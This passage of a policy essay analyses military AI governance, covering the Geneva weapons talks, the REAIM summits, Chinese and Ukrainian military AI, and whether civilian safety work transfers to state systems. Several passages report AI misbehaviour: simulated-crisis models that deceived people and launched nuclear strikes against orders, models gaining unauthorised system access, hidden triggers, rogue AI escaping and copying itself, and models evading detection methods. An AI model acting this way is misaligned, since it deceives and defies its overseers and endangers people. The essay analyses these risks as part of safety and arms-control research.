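Whether the law applies therefore depends on what a system is for, so the same code can be covered in one use and exempt in another. An army can always avoid the law's requirements by ordering a special version, but it has to pay for it. The cheaper it is to buy what hospitals, airports and banks already use, the more civilian safety engineering an army adopts without deciding to. The legal half of premise 4 is mostly right about oversight, because exemptions keep outsiders from checking what armies do. It is much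 weaker as a claim about design, at least for products that, unlike targeting systems, have civilian customers.

### The talks in Geneva

International law could fill some of this gap. Since 2014, states have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs. Decisions require consensus, so any one party can block them.

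Civilian researchers helped to start these talks. The roboticist Noel Sharkey and several colleagues founded a committee for robot arms control in 2009, and in 2015 thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed a letter calling for a ban on offensive weapons beyond meaningful human control. Researchers have continued to advise states. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes a meeting of 96 states in New York in May 2025, at which experts gave briefings on technical, legal and ethical questions.

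Much of the argument has been about definitions. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the description of the weapons. Most states wanted to delete it, partly because keeping it might exempt a system built to destroy equipment, even if that system injured people. Bruun and colleagues point out that these disputes, though they look technical, reflect what each state wants to keep out of a future agreement.

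By July 2026 the group of government experts had a draft with requirements that would be familiar to a test engineer. *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), lists the main ones. A weapon's operation had to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and states had to test it in realistic and varied conditions. They could not use a weapon whose effects they were unable to anticipate and limit. The ICRC proposed going further by banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A bus, unlike a tank, may carry soldiers in the morning and schoolchildren in the afternoon.

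But the experts' final session in September weakened the text's safeguards. American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising it on the last day, with the UN's cameras off and outside observers out of the room, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which summarises a *Washington Post* investigation. They removed the requirements that weapons be predictable and reliable, that users consider ethics, and that people review targets an AI has identified. The revised text also omits the references to explainability, traceability, and the design and development of weapons. 谭 (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, adds that smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes.

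The two countries mostly cut the material that owed most to engineers. Yet the Pentagon asks for several of the same things at home. Its five principles include traceability and reliability, and NSPM-11, the American national security memo of June 2026, requires reliable AI. The United States therefore seems to object less to these properties than to other countries holding it to them. This is worse news for researchers who want a treaty than for those who want American weapons to be reliable.

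The deleted rule on reviewing targets would have been harder to comply with. The *Washington Post* had reported that the US military used Anthropic's chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. Several teams can work at once, so each target may have had a longer review than that, but requiring a thorough review would have slowed the campaign or taken many more people.

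The revised text still ties compliance with international law to human control and judgement. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) described the text as a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. Attention then moved to the CCW's review conference in November.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Peru's ambassador had proposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty, with a draft ready by 2028 and fifteen days of talks each year. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons at the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto.

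Negotiators in Geneva weakened the proposal in stages. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces the changes in wording through the last night. Løvold works for a group that wants a treaty, but the account is specific and consistent with news agency reports. The "protocol" that states would negotiate became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning, the text still called on states to negotiate an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate". By half past three, the text no longer included the prohibitions, and states would only "elaborate" an instrument.

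Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the experts now have until the end of 2028 to draft a text, and that states will decide afterwards whether it should be legally binding. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one. A diplomat from a country that wanted new laws said the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse", according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026).

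These talks have achieved little in twelve years. There is no public record of any state cancelling or redesigning a weapon because of them. They have given diplomats a shared vocabulary, much of it from civilian researchers and lawyers, and made it harder for a government to claim that nobody had thought about the problem.

The parties to the same convention have not passed a new law regulating weapons for 30 years, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). The convention was more successful in 1995, when they banned lasers designed to blind people. Several years earlier, the Red Cross had brought together eye specialists, physicists and military lawyers to work out what such lasers would do. In the autumn of 1995 the Pentagon cancelled a portable laser weapon that could have damaged soldiers' eyes. Outside experts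 therefore helped to stop a weapon before armies used it widely. However, autonomy is worth far more to a military than blinding lasers were, since those lasers did little that bullets could not, and the ban still let armies use other lasers to measure distance and guide bombs.

Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate one outside the CCW, without the countries that object, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined the mine treaty, but more than 160 countries did, and its members destroyed tens of millions of mines. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all of which border Russia or its ally Belarus, announced that they were leaving because of the Russian threat. Dafoe's adaptationism predicts that restraint will last only until a threatening neighbour makes it dangerous. Still, the treaty had bound the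 three Baltic states for about 20 years and Finland and Poland for about 13, and most of its members have stayed.

### The summits and the nuclear statement

Governments have also tried non-binding agreements. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM. At the first, in The Hague in 2023, about 60 countries endorsed a call to action, including the United States and China. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed a longer text, but China did not. At the third, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, including Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine, but not the United States or China.

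The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the situation a "prisoner's dilemma", according to BTW Media. Each country would like everyone to be careful but fears being the only careful one. The race models are based on the same logic, which would support premise 1, that competition forces states to put advantage before safety.

Rivalry with China doesn't explain the summit very well, though. The Spanish text called for measures such as clear human responsibility, risk assessments and thorough testing, and no court could enforce it, so a country that signed would have given up almost no military advantage. The American position also changed between 2024 and 2025, when China was about as serious a rival in both years. The United States voted for a UN resolution on military AI in 2024, then joined Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi in voting against a similar one in 2025, according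 to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The administration had changed between the votes, and the new one objected that the resolution might lead to global governance of the technology.

Researchers contributed more to the summits than to most diplomacy. After the first summit, the Dutch government set up a commission of outside experts, which published its guidance in September 2025. It recommended that states build responsibility into a system from the design stage onwards. An army could follow this advice without waiting for a treaty, but none has publicly said that it changed a programme because of it.

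China and the United States have reached one agreement on military AI. On 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, both governments announced that the leaders had affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Civilian researchers had helped prepare for the agreement through unofficial talks on military AI, which the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University had run since 2019. Chinese and American experts could discuss the subject there when their governments would not.

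The statement probably changed no programme. The Pentagon had already promised the same thing in 2022, and no leader is eager to hand that decision to a machine. The statement also covers only the decision itself, and neither leader mentioned the warning systems that inform it. Suppose an AI warning system tells a president that 200 missiles will land in twelve minutes, and a second AI system recommends targets for a reply. The president still decides, so both countries have kept their word, but nearly everything the president knows about the attack has come from software. Researchers who want to reduce the danger would have to work on the warning system.

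### Civilian laboratories and the Chinese army

China's army has, in principle, easier access to civilian AI than the Pentagon. Under its policy of *military-civil fusion*, the government pushes universities and companies to share technology with the armed forces, and a 2017 law requires organisations to support intelligence work. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou of Georgetown University reviewed nearly 3,000 notices of AI-related military contracts from 2023 and 2024 for *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025). They found that state-owned arms companies and institutes remained central, but that the suppliers also included civilian universities and many young private firms.

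China's army and its contractors can also just download a model. In February 2025 the state arms maker Norinco showed a military vehicle that drove itself with the help of a model from DeepSeek, a private company in Hangzhou.

Some of the American evidence therefore does not apply to China. No Chinese developer has publicly refused the army a particular use of its model, and one that did could hardly expect a judge to protect it. Company limits and lawsuits, which at least delayed and embarrassed the Pentagon, are close to useless there. Published research can still be useful, because Chinese weapons engineers can read a paper on hidden triggers as easily as American ones can, and have the same reason to worry about such triggers.

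*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reviews 59 journal articles by Chinese military and defence industry experts from 2017 to 2022. Many of these experts doubted that the army was ready for AI. They complained about poor data, vulnerable networks and inadequate testing, and feared that commanders could not trust systems whose reasoning nobody understood. In July 2025 the army's newspaper, the *PLA Daily*, published an article warning that humanoid robots in combat could kill indiscriminately and calling for research on the ethics and law of using them.

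When these writers ask for "controllable" AI, they usually mean AI that does what the commander wants. The terms "steerability" and "controllability" in NSPM-11 have a similar meaning, and both uses leave open whether the commander's order is lawful.

China's diplomacy shows that a demand for human control can rule out very little. In papers for the UN talks, China has supported banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it describes by five features. Such a weapon is lethal, acts with no human involvement at any stage, cannot be stopped once it has started, kills indiscriminately and may learn by itself to go beyond what people expect. If a weapon must have all five features to count, the ban would cover almost no weapons that militaries would want, and it would allow a drone swarm that can be switched off.

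### The Qiushi essay and the army

In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that some of the most advanced models were already showing signs of slipping out of human control, and that rapidly self-improving AI might threaten humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, thought no Chinese outlet of such authority had used stronger words about this danger. In the same month, according to the news site ifeng, China's economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and introduce safety standards covering systems from development to retirement.

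Civilian scientists probably contributed to this. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua who has signed international statements on the risk of losing control of AI, received a personal letter from Xi in 2024. When the party's leaders held a study session on AI in April 2025, a university professor gave the lecture, and Xi told them that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable. China may work like the centralised Soviet system, where Evangelista found that few scientists could reach the leader, but one who persuaded him could change policy.

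Such statements can be read in two ways. The first is that the party means them and the army will have to comply. The Chinese army belongs to the party, not the state, and the party has spent decades making sure that no general can act on his own. It would not want a system that might ignore an order or that an enemy could turn against it. An AI that started a clash in the Taiwan Strait by mistake would take the choice between war and peace away from Xi. If this reading is right, officials in Beijing should be interested in research on detecting hidden aims in models or making them obey.

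On the second reading, the statements are about civilian AI and diplomacy and do not bind the army. The *Qiushi* essay concerned global governance, a subject on which China wants to look more responsible than the United States, and an economic planning agency has no authority over the armed forces. China's Data Security Law of 2021 leaves military data to the Central Military Commission, the party body that runs the armed forces. This resembles the European exemption and suggests that the planned standards will also leave out the military. The army has also kept buying weapons, and in September 2025 it paraded new uncrewed aircraft and undersea drones through Beijing. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* argues that China and the United States are both abandoning efforts to limit AI in war.

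The second reading is better supported as an account of what binds the army, because nobody outside it can point to a programme that such a statement has delayed or changed. But the first may still be right about what the army wants. The party's need for control would make the army cautious about unpredictable systems even without an essay in *Qiushi*. That need could also have the opposite effect. Party leaders have long complained that their officers cannot judge a situation or make decisions on their own. If they came to believe that an AI followed orders more reliably than officers did, party control would become a reason to give AI more of the officers' work.

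A Chinese military test standard for AI, or a published account of a system that failed to meet one, would help settle the matter. Without either, the American finding about premise 3 applies best to China. The Chinese army has good reasons to adopt safety findings that keep a system obedient, but there is little sign that it adopts any others.

### Ukraine's drones

The Arms Control Association's *Geopolitics and the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons Systems* explains that armed forces want AI weapons because they are fast and efficient and put fewer soldiers at risk. Ukraine, which has fewer soldiers than Russia, has urgently needed all three advantages since the full-scale invasion of 2022.

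Small drones became Ukraine's most important weapon, and Russia learned to jam the radio link between drone and pilot. Ukrainian engineers responded with cheap modules that steer the drone for the last few hundred metres. The pilot picks a target on the screen, and the software keeps the drone on course when the picture breaks up. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in 2025 that such guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. A unit then needs one or two drones for each hit instead of five to ten, an advantage that no ethics paper could have persuaded Ukraine to give up.

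A scientist could not have stopped the military use of computer vision by leaving the field. Joseph Redmon, who created a widely used open-source program for detecting objects in pictures, gave up computer vision research in 2020 because he disliked its military uses. Other people kept improving the software, and many drone developers start with open-source vision models of this kind.

Both sides in the war also answered jamming with another design, a drone that trails a thin optical fibre. The fibre carries the picture back to the pilot, and radio signals cannot disrupt it. The pilot sees the target until the moment of impact and can turn away if it proves to be an ambulance. These drones carry less and cannot fly as far, so they have not replaced the others, but they spread quickly on both sides even though they keep a person in control throughout. Nobody chose them for that reason, and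 civilian safety researchers can't claim credit. They are still evidence that even in the hardest competition, two designs can work and one can leave more room for human judgement than the other.

Full autonomy has also come more slowly than the pressure would suggest. Activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) said that armed drones able to strike on their own had appeared in some conflict zones but that armies had not yet used them widely. Technical limits probably explain this better than restraint does. Cheap drones still mistake one side's trucks for the other's, which gives commanders reason to keep a pilot in charge. Research that fixed this fault would make the drones safer for Ukrainian soldiers but would also remove one of the main reasons for keeping the pilot.

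## What follows for voluntary and civilian safety work

Many of Ukraine's drones steer themselves with software that began as open civilian research. This overlap makes it hard to test premise 5, that what states build strongly affects how AI develops overall, because much state AI is civilian AI that states have adopted.

At present, states mostly follow the civilian frontier. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a paper from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) complained that the United States had little ability to use the most powerful models for many of its most important defence needs, which they blamed on a lack of computing infrastructure and slow procurement. The Pentagon has bought models much faster since then, but it still gets what its suppliers chose to develop.

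State AI can still matter more than its quantity suggests. One warning system that reports a nonexistent attack can do more damage than a million people's everyday use of a chatbot. Hendrycks and colleagues think that if only one state had superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, that state could speed up all its later weapons research and perhaps escape nuclear deterrence. If they are right, a single state project could matter more than all other AI.

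So premise 5 is plausible as a claim about what is at stake. But civilian AI could also cause a catastrophe without any government's involvement. Generous and colleagues worry that AI will help small groups make biological weapons, and that a model might escape human control and copy itself. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The sceptics' conclusion follows only if state AI matters so much more than civilian AI that making civilian AI safer hardly changes the total risk.

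### A sum with invented numbers

Suppose civilian-built AI carries 6 points of risk and state-built AI carries 4, where a point is roughly a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. Suppose also that civilian safety work halves the risk from civilian-built AI. These figures are invented, and only the way they combine matters.

If 60 percent of this proportional reduction transfers to state systems, their risk falls by 60 percent of 50 percent, which is 30 percent, from 4 points to 2.8. Displacement works in the opposite direction. If it raises state risk by a quarter, the 4 points become 5. The table shows the total risk, and repeats the sum for a world in which states build most of the dangerous AI:

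| | Civilian 6, state 4 | Civilian 1, state 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Before any safety work | 10 | 10 |
| Civilian risk halved, no transfer | 7 | 9.5 |
| Civilian risk halved, 60 percent transfer | 5.8 | 6.8 |
| Civilian risk halved, no transfer, displacement | 8 | 11.75 |

If states ignore civilian research completely, there is no transfer, but with a split of 6 and 4 the total risk still falls from 10 to 7. The sceptics' conclusion therefore holds only if states are indifferent and either civilian-built AI carries only a small part of the risk or displacement is large.

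With a split of 1 and 9, which is closer to what the sceptics believe, halving civilian risk saves only 0.5 points by itself. Transfer is worth much more in this case, accounting for 2.7 of the 3.2 points saved. Even if only a ninth of the reduction transferred, that transfer would do as much good as halving all the risk from civilian AI. Anyone convinced that states will dominate AI therefore has a strong reason to work on transfer.

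Displacement is also more dangerous in that world. To cancel the benefit of the civilian work, it would have to raise state risk by 75 percent with a split of 6 and 4, but by less than 6 percent with a split of 1 and 9. Displacement is mainly a problem for refusals and usage limits, though. Publishing a way to find hidden triggers in a model, for example, gives no army a reason to change supplier.

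How a person splits the points depends on which disasters they fear. Someone who worries about a home-made epidemic would put most of the points on civilian AI, while someone who worries about accidental nuclear war would put most on state AI. Nobody has measured the split, and people who agree on all the facts could still disagree about it.

Some civilian safety findings transfer better than others. The military version of an OpenAI model kept nearly all of the original's refusals, but British police chiefs gave up a fairer face-matching threshold within about a month. The 60 percent in the table would be an average over cases this different. Risk compensation would lower that figure, because an army that trusts its AI more may give it more to do.

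A displacement effect of a quarter would mean, for example, that a headquarters replaced an AI that made four serious mistakes a year with one that made five. This happens only if the new supplier is less careful. The Pentagon now offers xAI's Grok model, and it isn't obvious how careful xAI is compared with Anthropic. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) noted in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that xAI's safety framework was the only one to name the tests it would use to track dangerous capabilities, but that it didn't say which scores would trigger a response. Without a public comparison of how the military versions of these models fail, outsiders can't tell whether switching suppliers raises the risk.

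### Supplying the state or refusing

The argument for supplying a military is that a careful supplier brings more safety research into military AI and keeps a less careful supplier from taking its place. It also has opportunities to influence the work that a company gives up by refusing to sell. OpenAI says that it will not give the Pentagon models without safety training, that its safety and alignment researchers will have clearances to help with the work, and that it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. The Pentagon also planned a working group in which AI companies, cloud providers and officials would discuss new capabilities and privacy.

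However, a supplier's limits may be weaker than they sound. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* reports that an OpenAI employee, asked where the contract prohibited bulk data analysis, could not point to a specific clause. The article says OpenAI's control over its safety software may be a stronger argument than the contract.

A careful supplier can also increase how much AI an army uses. Suppose its model makes 20% fewer mistakes per task than the alternative, but is so useful that the army gives it 25% more tasks. The army then has as many mistakes as before (0.8 × 1.25 = 1) and depends more on AI.

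Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, argues for refusing particular uses of AI. He thinks fully autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defence and does not reject them permanently. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make such systems more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

He also promised that, if the Pentagon dropped Anthropic, the company would help it move to another provider without disrupting operations. That was responsible towards soldiers relying on Claude, but it gave up most of the leverage that a refusal could have given the company. Anthropic had to choose between the two, and it is hard to argue that it should have chosen leverage during military operations.

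The main objection to refusing to supply these customers is that they will buy from someone else. When three large technology companies stopped selling facial recognition to American police in 2020, the police kept buying from others. A refusal is more likely to matter if the company is well ahead of its rivals or if they refuse too. The public can also learn something new from a refusal, as it did from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. If none of these conditions holds, a company will probably do more good as a supplier, provided it can see how the customer uses its model and is prepared to leave.

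### Research that armies want

Researchers can also increase transfer by choosing problems that armies want solved. Generous and colleagues describe some of this demand. They want disciplined monitoring for rogue AI (AI that has escaped human control), an isolated computer on which to study it in realistic conditions, and teams ready to respond if a malicious AI escapes. They doubt that anyone could deter such an AI with threats, because deterrence requires an enemy who wants to avoid punishment.

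Civilian researchers already study how models deceive people and hide their aims. A researcher who wants to influence a weapons laboratory should therefore explain how a model might disobey its operators before explaining how it might harm anyone else.

Military demand may pull safety research away from other problems. If the money goes to detecting disobedient models, fewer people may work on preventing systems from obeying harmful orders or mistaking civilians for fighters. Universities and foundations can partly correct for this by funding work that no military customer wants.

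Secrecy is another problem. Generous and colleagues complain that developers train AI on the practices people use to detect malicious behaviour, which they compare to giving an enemy one's war plans. They have a point, since a model that has read about a detection method may evade it. But if researchers kept their methods secret, hospitals, smaller companies and other countries could not use them either. Publishing the methods but not the test questions, as an intelligence agency could, would avoid most of these problems.

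### Safety in the shared model

Safety training that stays with a model when a state adapts it could be the most effective way for civilian research to shape state AI, because no officer has to read a paper or approve a new procedure.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, recommends that developers of certain AI systems make a strong argument that those systems will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. The recommendation applies to AI that people rely on heavily, that has access to sensitive assets, and that could sabotage them without anyone noticing. The argument could draw on tests of whether the model can cause such damage unnoticed, and on evidence that it has no tendency to deceive its users. Anthropic expects the danger to arise first inside AI companies and later in governments. An air force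 that bought a model backed by such evidence would benefit even if it had never asked for the evidence.

Retraining a model for military use could remove its civilian safety training. Vincent reported in September that the Pentagon had begun to deploy frontier models tuned for military use. Military customers object to refusals, but they have good reason to keep a model honest with its operators, so honesty should survive retraining better than refusals do.

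A fault in a shared model can also reach everyone who uses it. Suppose an air force, a hospital chain and a bank all use versions of one model, and its developer missed a hidden trigger. An enemy who found the trigger could attack all three on the same day. States could reduce this danger by using several unrelated models for their most important tasks, though civilian researchers would then have to make each of them safe.

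### Promises and laws

Critics of voluntary restraint argue that it only hands the lead to less careful developers. Anthropic now accepts a version of this argument. In its original policy of September 2023, it committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It dropped this commitment in February 2026, arguing in its new policy that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

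To apply this reasoning to the sum above, suppose a careful company accounts for 1 of the 6 points of civilian risk and its rivals for the other 5. If the company pauses, it removes 1 point. But if its customers and engineers move to the rivals and this raises the rivals' risk by more than a fifth, the total goes up.

The old pledge still had some value. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, largely accept Anthropic's reasoning but see drawbacks in the change. A pause would have been a credible signal that the company considered the danger serious, and might have pushed others to act. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. But the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. The policy also let the company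 lower its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones.

The better defence of voluntary restraint is that it sets norms that legislators can later turn into law. Holden Karnofsky, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalls that such policies were partly meant to force developers to work urgently on reducing risks. Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted such frameworks. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act have since begun to require developers to publish them.

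Legislators might have regulated frontier AI without these examples, but the frameworks gave them practices that companies had already shown they could follow. A promise that restrains one company for two and a half years can therefore still have an effect after the company weakens it. These laws apply to developers, though, so they affect state security bodies indirectly, mostly through the models that armies buy.

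Anthropic also acknowledges what did not work. It had hoped that when a model reached a dangerous level, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. But once its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, and the tests were not enough to show that it was high. A laboratory trial took so long that more powerful models were available before it ended. The company adds that safety has so far had little influence on federal policy.

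The main objection to pressing for law instead of promises is that legislatures are slow, and a law that relies on a danger threshold has the same problem as a company policy if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it. Laws that require developers to publish their tests and reasoning are easier to write, because they don't depend on knowing in advance how to tell when a model is dangerous. Williams and Freund also argue persuasively that if Anthropic believes no company can solve the problem alone, it should push harder for regulation.

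### Verification for arms control

States could also agree to limit military AI if they could check that others were complying. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue that AI researchers have to take a leading role in arms control because diplomats lack the tools and definitions they would need. Fujimoto and Benz work at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, and presented this position at a leading machine learning conference.

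The treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles prohibited the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. Inspectors could distinguish the two by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. AI inspectors have no comparable test. They could examine every number in a model without learning whether it would start a war, because interpretability research cannot yet provide evidence that experts on all sides would accept.

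Fujimoto and Benz also cite experiments in which language models played national leaders in simulated crises. In a 2024 study, all five models tended to escalate, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. In a 2025 study of 12 newer models, some deceived people without being told to and launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Two governments could therefore sign a treaty in good faith without either knowing whether its own AI would comply. These were role-playing exercises with models that are now old, so they are weak evidence of how a fielded system would behave. But even if such behaviour is rare, a government would still find it difficult to check whether its AI would comply.

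They propose research on which parts of a system inspectors could see, such as its weights, code, training data and logs, and on how to inspect these without exposing military secrets. They also suggest using tamper-resistant equipment to monitor the computing power that armies use for AI. They think computing power may predict danger better in military AI than in AI generally, and want researchers to test this.

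This last proposal would work less well when an army adapts a commercial model, which takes little computing power because the company has already done the expensive training. A limit on military computing would miss most of the computing used to make the system, while a limit on all computing would also affect hospitals and film studios. Monitoring would work better for a state that trains its own models from scratch.

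Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge several objections to arms control. Openness can show an enemy where to attack. The Biological Weapons Convention never got inspections, partly because many private laboratories do research with both peaceful and military uses, and software is even harder to inspect. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. Fujimoto and Benz reply that these obstacles make the risks more urgent. If binding limits are impossible for now, they favour proceeding cautiously and continuing to talk. They also point to confidence-building measures, in which states reduce risk by sharing information without limiting what they have.

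Verification research is worth doing now because methods take years to develop and political opportunities can be short. Urgency does not make a treaty more likely, and researchers can't create the political will for one, but they can have a method ready if the will appears, as scientists did with the sealed instruments that Khrushchev offered in 1962.

The research might be useful even without a treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues would rely on deterrence. Each state would threaten to hack a rival's AI project, or even attack its data centres, if the rival tried to gain dominance through AI. To keep this stable, they recommend that states make their data centres more transparent to one another, because a state that could not tell which of a rival's data centres housed a weapons project might attack one that ran commercial services.

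### Slowing the civilian frontier

Since states rely on civilian models, civilian developers could slow down state AI by slowing themselves down. This is the most direct way to use the state's dependence on the AI industry. It would reduce the risk from both civilian and state AI, and give researchers time to make the next models safer before armies adopted them.

But the effect on states may be limited. Generous and colleagues observe that open models are not far behind the industry's best and that the United States cannot control what foreign developers release. Suppose the best downloadable model is nine months behind those of the leading companies, and those companies stop completely. If open developers keep their pace, an army loses about nine months and then continues with open models. It would also get less support from people who understand the models it uses.

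A slowdown also shrinks the leading developers' lead, and in the race models a small lead gives the leader more reason to cut back on safety. These problems are less serious if all leading developers, including those in China, slow down and can check on each other. The case for slowing down therefore depends heavily on the verification research that Fujimoto and Benz want.

A government that thought its companies were falling behind could also take over AI development. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act may let the president control the distribution of essential materials and services. The government could reserve computing power for its own project, which would in effect ban frontier training elsewhere, without owning any AI company. Lawyers dispute whether this would be feasible, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

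### If governments took over frontier development

Proposals to take over AI companies now come from several directions. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has called for the government to own half of each large AI company, and that senior Trump administration officials have held preliminary talks with companies about acquiring shares or sharing profits. In October, Ackerman (2026) argued from the left in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* that such a dangerous technology cannot be left to oligarchs. In 2024, a congressional commission had already urged a project modelled on the Manhattan Project.

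A government shareholding in AI companies would change less than a single state project would, because the companies would still compete, publish research and have other customers. The R Street Institute mainly objects that officials would decide which firms and technical solutions to support, and that this would hold back innovation. A shareholding would also create a safety problem, because a government that profits from a model has less reason to stop its release.

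A single state project would move most of the risk from the civilian side to the state side, as in the split of 1 and 9. Civilian safety work would then matter almost entirely through transfer to the state side. Companies would lose their power to refuse, and displacement at home would disappear because the state would have no other supplier.

A single government AGI project could help or hinder the use of civilian safety research in the state's models. If the government hired the companies' safety teams along with everyone else, their methods would reach those models at once. But the project could also classify the research and tell the teams to hurry, and outsiders would have no commercial model to test new ideas on. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that competing companies have reasons to publish safety research and look for faults in each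 other's systems. With only one project, fewer people outside it would have the expertise to expose malpractice, such as someone secretly training a model to be loyal to them.

A single project would also end the race between Western companies. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that a later slowdown or halt might be easier to arrange with fewer developers. But China might respond by speeding up or by threatening sabotage. Forethought adds that a government that had centralised AI to beat China would find it politically harder to slow down at the crucial moment, even with a larger lead.

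Forethought tentatively concludes that centralisation would probably do more harm than good because it concentrates so much power, but stresses that it is very unsure. Other proposals try to spread the power out. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers a partnership between companies and several allied governments, and argues that sharing decisions over one computing cluster would make misuse less likely. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if the first such project might grow into a world government, it would be better run by a coalition of democracies, under temporary rules, than by one government or a private company.

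Hastings-Woodhouse asks what would make a takeover safer, without taking a position on whether it would be wise. Technical teams would have to report dangerous capabilities to the project's leaders at fixed intervals, whenever computing power grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed capability. The threshold for a report should be well below the threshold for a pause. For emergencies, the project could copy a channel that the United States set up in 1959 for urgent intelligence. Within a year, that channel cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

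Researchers who disagreed with a decision could complain through a formal process that had to resolve the complaint, and could stay anonymous by having someone else present it. Sandia's engineers could have used such a process when officials did not answer their warnings about nuclear weapons for years. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would have to approve important decisions such as training a new model or giving a system wider permissions. A separate team would estimate the chance of a catastrophe at each stage.

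These measures would have to be in place early. Forethought asks what would stop a project from ignoring its checks and balances once it became very powerful, and a board that Congress created afterwards might be unable to enforce its decisions. Civilian researchers can do much of the preparation while they still have access to frontier models. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that existing frameworks often leave danger thresholds vague, and a state project would need precise ones from its first day.
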